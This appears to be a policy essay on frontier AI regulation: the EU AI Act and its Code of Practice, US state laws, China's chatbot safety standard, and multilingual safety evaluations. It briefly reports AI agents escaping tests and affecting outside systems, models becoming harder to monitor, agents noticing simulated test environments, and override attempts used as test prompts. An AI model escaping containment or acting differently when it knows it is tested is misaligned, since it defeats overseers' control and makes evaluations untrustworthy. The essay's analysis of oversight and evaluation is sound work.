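The fixed rule is by far the easiest to enforce, because the inspector can repeat part of the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30 of the 200 tasks, or 15%, when it actually solved 60. The inspector reruns 40 tasks chosen at random. If the model performs as it did before, it should solve about 12 of them, while the developer's claim implies about six. The chance that it solves six or fewer is about 2%.

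However, the inspector can be certain of the score without knowing whether the model is safe, because attackers may use methods that the tasks don't cover and developers may train their models on similar tasks. The regulator would have to keep replacing the tasks, and it may lack the experts to do so.

Under the process standard, a developer could choose easy tests and set the trigger too high while its paperwork appeared to be in order. Only an inspector who knew enough about cyberattacks could spot the problem. Even a detailed document like OpenAI's framework leaves much room for judgement. Its top tier for cyber ability includes a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". This is much more specific than "dangerous", but reasonable people could disagree about how many systems count as "many".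 OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

The principle would cover new kinds of attack, but the regulator might have to prove in court that the tests were inadequate.

A law could reasonably combine these forms by requiring developers to run a short set of standard tests as a minimum, so that the regulator can compare them, and also to look for dangers that the standard tests miss. American pipeline rules similarly mix fixed requirements with company programmes.

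### The AI Act's broad requirements

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties according to risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and most other uses face hardly any duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

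For high-risk systems, the Act mixes process standards with principles. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. It must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Coglianese and Crum describe the requirement for the "statistical properties" of data as a fixed standard. But the Act only requires those properties to be appropriate, so a company making hiring software can't tell from this requirement how many older applicants its data should include.

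Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can use other methods, but must then demonstrate compliance themselves. New Zealand's "acceptable solutions" for buildings worked similarly.

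### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. That deadline would have left companies about 16 months before most of the high-risk duties applied in August 2026. The standards bodies missed both it and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The law would have been valid without the standards, but each company would have had to decide what "appropriate" meant, and might have rebuilt its product when the standards arrived. The EU therefore passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties were due to apply. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

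Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Omnibus cites both late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. Finishing the standards on time might therefore not have prevented it.

The Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies more certainty and removes a reason for standards committee members to work slowly. But if the standards are late again, companies will be back in the position they faced in 2026.

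The first harmonised standard under the Act, published in October 2026, covers quality management systems. Companies that follow it are presumed to conform with the Act's article on that subject, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The other standards were still in development, so companies could not yet get a similar presumption that their products were accurate enough. A management standard is probably easier to write than one on accuracy, because the same procedures can serve a company that makes hiring software and one that makes medical devices.

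### Who writes the standards

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined how these standards are written. Her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes a complaint from a civil society organisation, which objected that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. The organisation also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balanced representation of interests.

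The Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026 and let the Ombudsman's staff inspect documents. On 27 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she can't force it to comply.

The complaint matters because the Act leaves so much to the standards. If legislators write "appropriate accuracy" and a committee decides what that means for hiring software, the committee has made a political choice about how many mistakes job applicants must tolerate. Employees of AI companies have much of the necessary expertise, so excluding them would make the standards worse. But the public should at least be able to find out who took part. Publishing names and minutes should not delay the standards much, because it would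 take far less time than the drafting.

### The Code of Practice

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties under it. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

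The Code of Practice explains how to do this. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risk. For each model, the developer identifies the risks, which must include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, compares the results with risk tiers it defined itself, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and monitors the model after release. The process resembles an offshore safety case, except that the developer can release the model without the AI Office's approval.

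The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk, give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) analyses these requirements and includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility. Schuett and colleagues hoped the law would develop this way, with broad wording first and more specific guidance later. An inspector can easily check whether a company has named someone to oversee a risk, but would find it much harder to check whether engineers feel able to bring that person bad news, which was also a problem at Boeing.

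Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It presents the Code as a practical tool for compliance, but a company that follows the Code could still, in principle, breach the Act.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month, it used its enforcement powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

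It was unclear whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubted that the Act covered agents that escaped from a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

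The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an attack on a hospital's network does just as much harm if the model behind it was unfinished. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the text, because the exception for real-world testing seems meant for planned trials rather than escapes. The exemption would not help a company whose model was already on sale when it escaped, so whether it applies may depend on the incident. Legislators could avoid the dispute by making the duty to contain a model apply from the start of training.

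On 6 November, the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them, what happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

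Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports that the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August questions.

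Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and investigations as a possible later one, although some news outlets already called this an investigation. By early December, the Commission had not fined either company or announced a finding that either had broken the Act. Four months is too short to call this a failure, but the case shows that a regulator that relies on companies' reports can miss incidents the companies have not noticed. The AI Office would learn more if developers had to log what their agents do outside the test environment and let officials inspect the logs.

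### Three state laws and a White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have written their own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

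At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

| | California | New York | Illinois | White House accord |
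|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Required | Required | Required | No legal duty |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required | Promised |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Civil penalties | None |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. A company that breaks its promises can now be penalized, unlike when these policies were voluntary. But California doesn't have to approve the framework, whereas HSE must approve an offshore safety case. A cautious lawyer will want the company to promise as little as possible, and a company that promises little can comply easily.

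An audit has the same limitation if the auditor only checks whether a company does what its framework promises. Such an audit would catch a company that skipped its own tests but not one that had promised only easy tests. Auditors would be more useful if they also had to give an opinion on whether the framework is adequate.

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million state penalty would be only 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. Bad publicity may matter more to such a company than the state penalty. Bad publicity may also be the only real sanction under the accord, and it works only if the public learns what the auditor concluded.

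### Washington after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Uuk, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that voter surveys attributed the result partly to concerns about AI and data centres. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so the elections had not changed the law as of December. Trump remains president, and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

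The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal a state law. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* reports that the United States declined to join a French plan for G7 countries to test advanced models and share information about incidents. An official said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy, and pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry.

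A federal law therefore looks more likely than it did before the elections, but far from certain. Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further, or it could replace the state laws. Replacing them would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but a weak federal law could leave the public with less protection than Californians have now. Until Congress acts, the binding duties specific to frontier AI come from the states.

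### One framework for California and Europe

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and much of the framework serves both. OpenAI identifies severe risks, tests its models, assigns them to risk tiers, protects their weights and has a plan for responding to incidents. A single report on a model can serve as both the "Model Report" in Europe and the "Transparency Report" in California. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

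The law seems to have widened the range of risks that OpenAI covers. The new framework includes the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. That threshold is close to California's and far below the one for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The new framework also includes harmful manipulation, one of the EU's required categories, although OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

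Other duties remain local:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Company responsible | OpenAI OpCo LLC | OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks |
| Amount of training that brings a model under the law | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Updating the report on a model | When releasing a new or substantially modified model | When the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, with a decision on updating the most capable models every six months |
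| Reporting an incident in which a model causes a death | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Within 10 days under the Code |

New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. A company could handle most differences in deadlines by following the strictest one everywhere. It would still have to send separate reports, because neither California nor the AI Office accepts the other's judgement in place of its own. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, but no such rule exists.

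Using one document for several laws can also obscure what each law requires, as OpenAI's section on outside experts shows. Virkkunen says that EU law requires the developer of a very capable model to have outside experts test it, although the Code allows some exceptions. California has no such requirement. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. This wording doesn't excuse OpenAI from using them when the EU requires it, and the company may well do so. But someone reading the framework can't tell when outside testing is compulsory, and because the framework doesn't promise such testing, a regulator can't easily accuse OpenAI of violating it by not using outside experts.

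## Chatbot safety tests across languages and countries

European and American laws mostly let AI developers choose their own safety tests. China's national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services specifies how many test questions a company needs, how many answers to check and what share must be acceptable. Other countries could translate the questions and count answers the same way. But the same model often gets a different score in another language, and it can be hard to tell whether the model is really less safe in that language.

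### China's question banks

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

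The company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce risky content | 2,000 | 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
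| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the first 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of a list of topics, such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank is a good idea, because without it a company could pass by making a chatbot that refuses anything difficult. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, likewise calls refusal an incomplete measure. A model can appear to refuse and still give harmful information, or it can reject harmless requests.

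The required sizes of the question banks are fixed rules, and the pass marks are result standards. The standard also contains process requirements, such as regular security audits and a new assessment after important updates. Each company writes its own questions, so two companies that both score 92% may have passed tests of very different difficulty.

It is not entirely clear how binding the numbers are. The 90% mark is in the main text, while the bank sizes, samples and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for Reference". A vendor's catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists the whole standard as "recommended". But the standard supports the filing process that public chatbots in China must complete, so a company probably can't ignore it. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models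 so quickly.

### What a 90% pass mark can miss

Suppose exactly 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. In random samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so about 95% of samples would give a score between 88.1% and 91.9%. If the pass mark is 90%, a chatbot with a true rate of 89% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 88% would pass about 3% of the time. If the developer of the 89% chatbot could draw three separate samples and report the best, the chance of passing would rise to more than 40%.

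The sample is therefore large enough to identify a chatbot that is clearly below the pass mark. A bigger problem is that an average can hide a complete failure on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it answered everything else well. The refusal test might also miss this failure. A sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would contain about 12 of the 20 questions on terrorism, and failing only those 12 would leave a refusal rate of 96%.

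A high overall score can also hide failures in one language. The question banks must cover every language the service supports, but the standard sets no minimum number of questions or separate pass mark for each language. If 100 of the 2,000 questions were in a second language, the chatbot could fail all of them and still score up to 95%.

The score also gives a mildly rude answer the same weight as a dangerous one. It is based on questions the company selected, which may not resemble what users ask. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but does not require different questions for the second test, though monthly updates should help. None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping someone make a biological weapon or an AI agent breaking into outside computers, although a general entry covers content that the law prohibits.

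### Safety results in other languages

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) describes two early studies from 2023, by Yong and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, which found that models were more likely to give harmful responses in languages with little training text.

In the broadest recent comparison, an international network of government AI safety institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. People who knew each language judged whether the responses were acceptable.

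On average, 85.1% of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Other languages usually did slightly worse than English but stayed within about 10% to 15% of it. French was only about 1% behind English overall, but it was 8 to 10 points behind on attempts to override instructions and 6 to 8 points ahead on one set of privacy questions. In the comparison of Korean and English, 127 attempts to override instructions worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if language made no difference.

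*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found a much larger gap. Models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of training text, 78.9% in languages with a moderate amount, and 43.9% in languages with little. They still answered harmless requests in languages with little training text, so they had not simply stopped following instructions.

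The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. The institutes accepted any harmless response, even nonsense, whereas the second study counted refusals. The institutes also included some innocent prompts, which a model can answer safely in any language, and this makes the gap between languages look smaller. The refusal figures may exaggerate the danger, since an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to a criminal.

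*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured models' internal refusal signals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the signal they produced in English, though the models still seemed to represent what the prompts meant. The study of refusal rates similarly found that models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in less-used languages. This is encouraging for developers, because connecting existing knowledge to a refusal may be easier than teaching a model a language.

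For AI agents, the pattern is less clear. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's next exercise, which tested two models in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The average pass rate was about 46% for the first model and 23% for the second. The first model did better in English, but the second did not. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

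An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to operate the software, as well as by causing harm, so these pass rates do not mean that the agents caused harm more than half the time. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. Some agents also noticed that the environment was simulated, which makes any result harder to apply to real use.

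Mistral Large and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. The gaps may be smaller in the best models of late 2026, but a developer would need to test each language to know.

### Four reasons for a different score

A model may score differently in another language because it doesn't know the language well. In the institutes' multilingual exercise, a Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model replied with barely comprehensible text about a film star. The Telugu annotator reported that many responses counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. Poor language ability can therefore make a model look safe, and its safety score could fall as it learns the language.

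*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, uses a method meant to avoid this problem. The researchers gave models fixed answers, rather than having them write their own, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. This separates a model's preferences from its grammar, but its preference between two given answers may be a poor guide to what it would write for a user.

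Translation can also change what a test prompt asks. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, while the Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy". The Malay prompt sounded more innocent, so a more helpful answer to it was not good evidence of weaker safeguards. Tests for agents are even harder to translate, because a name in the task has to match the same name in the software. When translators changed the name in only one place, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

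Sometimes the response is the same but the grader makes a mistake. The institutes used another AI model to grade responses and had people check its work. One Swahili response began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the automated grader marked it as not a refusal. In Farsi, where refusals often come after an explanation, the grader tended to detect only refusals at the beginning.

Such mistakes can change whether a model passes. For 400 Japanese responses from one model, the automated grader found 41 unacceptable, while the human annotators found those 41 and 40 more. The acceptable share was 89.75% by the grader's count and 79.75% by the annotators'. If a regulator required 90%, the model would have failed narrowly by the first count and clearly by the second. For agents, Seah and colleagues found that automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending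 on the grader and language. Human judgments are not perfectly reliable either, as Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

Finally, people may agree about what a response says but disagree about whether it is harmful. One prompt asked for a poem to use without permission. Canada's annotators pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright there since 2016, because Canadian protection had ended 50 years after his death. British protection lasts 70 years, so a model that supplied the poem would help a user break the law in Britain but not in Canada.

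These causes need different remedies, and researchers can use fairly simple checks to separate them:

| Possible cause | Useful check |
|---|---|
| Weak language ability | Ask harmless questions in the same language and see whether the answers make sense |
| Poor translation | Have a native speaker write a new prompt with the same purpose |
| Mistaken grading | Have several native speakers grade the responses without seeing the software's verdict |
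| Disagreement about harm | Show people in both countries an accurate translation of the same response and ask them to explain their verdicts |

Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences in verdicts between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. This suggests that the human graders were fairly consistent. Safeguards may not explain the differences in output, however, because bad translations and weak language ability also change what a model writes. Hospitals had a similar difficulty with Epic's sepsis model, because a difference in how sepsis was defined could look like a difference between hospitals.

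### Shared tests and local work

In the institutes' exercises, Singapore ran most of the tests. All the institutes started from the same English prompts, used the same models and followed the same grading guide. Each institute handled one to three languages, translating or checking the prompts and grading the responses. The shared setup made the results fairly comparable, but some questions were still out of place. The Telugu set, for example, included questions about Japanese pupils, translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu.

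The prompts included 400 from AILuminate, a benchmark by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. AILuminate divides harmful responses into 12 categories. It was originally in English, and MLCommons has since extended it to other languages, starting with French. MLCommons keeps many of the benchmark's prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and grades a model partly by comparing it with reference models. Because the grade is partly relative, a model could get a respectable grade in a less-used language while giving many harmful answers, if the reference models are also weak in that language.

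Singapore's regional red-teaming exercise in late 2024 gave local people a larger role. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. More than 350 participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in the same group of models, in English and in their own languages. Experts in a country's language and culture are much more likely than someone translating a list from English to recognise a stereotype about one of its regions. But participants from one country may find more bias just because they are more skilled or persistent, so the totals do not reliably rank languages.

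| | Kept the same | Done locally |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes' exercises | Source prompts, models, most test runs and grading guide | Translation, human grading and a few new tasks |
| AILuminate | Harm categories and grading method | Versions of the prompts for each language |
| Singapore's red-teaming | Models and the broad subject of bias | The stereotypes to look for, the prompts and much of the judgement |

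Red-teaming is better for discovering harms that a shared list leaves out, while a fixed set of prompts is better for checking whether an updated model has improved. Researchers could use both by turning the problems that local participants find into prompts for the next fixed test.

The shared lists are also less neutral than they look. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the roles of ten institutes in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from grading responses to writing ten fraud tasks and the software for them, but there is no record of it running a model. Its researchers could add questions, but others decided the overall method. Kenya had less influence than its place on the list of participants suggests, though the missing record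 does not prove that it was unable to run the tests.

### One minimum or local definitions

A common minimum standard makes sense for harms that hardly depend on culture. Losing your savings to fraud is as harmful in Nairobi as in London. The same model often serves both cities, and weak protection in one language can endanger people elsewhere. Small countries would also benefit, because most cannot afford to write and run a complete set of tests. If developers had to meet the same minimum in every language they advertise, they could not treat poor safeguards in Swahili as normal.

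The strongest reason for local definitions is that a translated test can miss what hurts people in a particular place. *AfriGuard* warns that predefined categories may not suit African languages and cultures. Laws differ from place to place, as the Eliot example shows, and so do insults, stereotypes and the trusted institutions that a fraudster might imitate.

But "local culture" can also be used to justify censorship. China's list of risks puts promoting terrorism in the same group as harming the national image and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard on training data, notes that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The third question bank does not prevent this. It requires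 the chatbot to answer questions about China's history and political system, but the answers must still avoid the 31 risks, so a chatbot could meet both requirements by giving the official version.

Because one score covers all of these risks, a foreign buyer can't tell whether a chatbot that scored 88% lost points for helping criminals or for criticising the government. A reasonable test of a local rule is whether it protects identifiable people from harm or protects those in power from criticism. Some cases will be difficult, such as rules against religious insults that could lead to violence, but a rule against harming the national image clearly protects those in power.

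Culture can also become an excuse for weaker protection. In the institutes' multilingual exercise, a prompt suggested denying girls an education. The English response strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi one disagreed only subtly, saying that girls could benefit from school. Both counted as acceptable. The annotators thought Farsi responses were often indirect because a blunt refusal can seem impolite. Politeness is a good reason to accept a differently worded refusal, but not a less clear answer about whether girls should go to school.

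The choice of who represents a culture also matters. One person graded the Farsi responses, but more than 60 million people speak Farsi as their first language, and they do not all agree about girls' education. A government official might be an even worse choice. Test designers should include people who would suffer the harm and publish the disagreements as well as the majority view.

The best arrangement is probably a common minimum standard for serious harms to people, with local experts writing the prompts and a separate pass mark for each language. Countries could add their own requirements, but they would report those scores separately and could not use them to offset a failure on the common standard. People could then see which requirements a government had added in the name of safety.

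A large developer could afford this. To measure a pass rate of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, it would need about 384 responses per language (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03²). Nine languages would require about 3,500 responses, while the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for their multilingual exercise. Each response would need at least two graders, and measuring every kind of harm separately would take many more responses.

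Countries would also need to be able to repeat the tests when a developer updates its model. Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects and the institutes' exercises, and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at best partly independent. To get a credible Swahili score, the network could give Kenya's institute the resources to run the test itself, on terms that prevent a funder or developer from withdrawing them because of a bad result.
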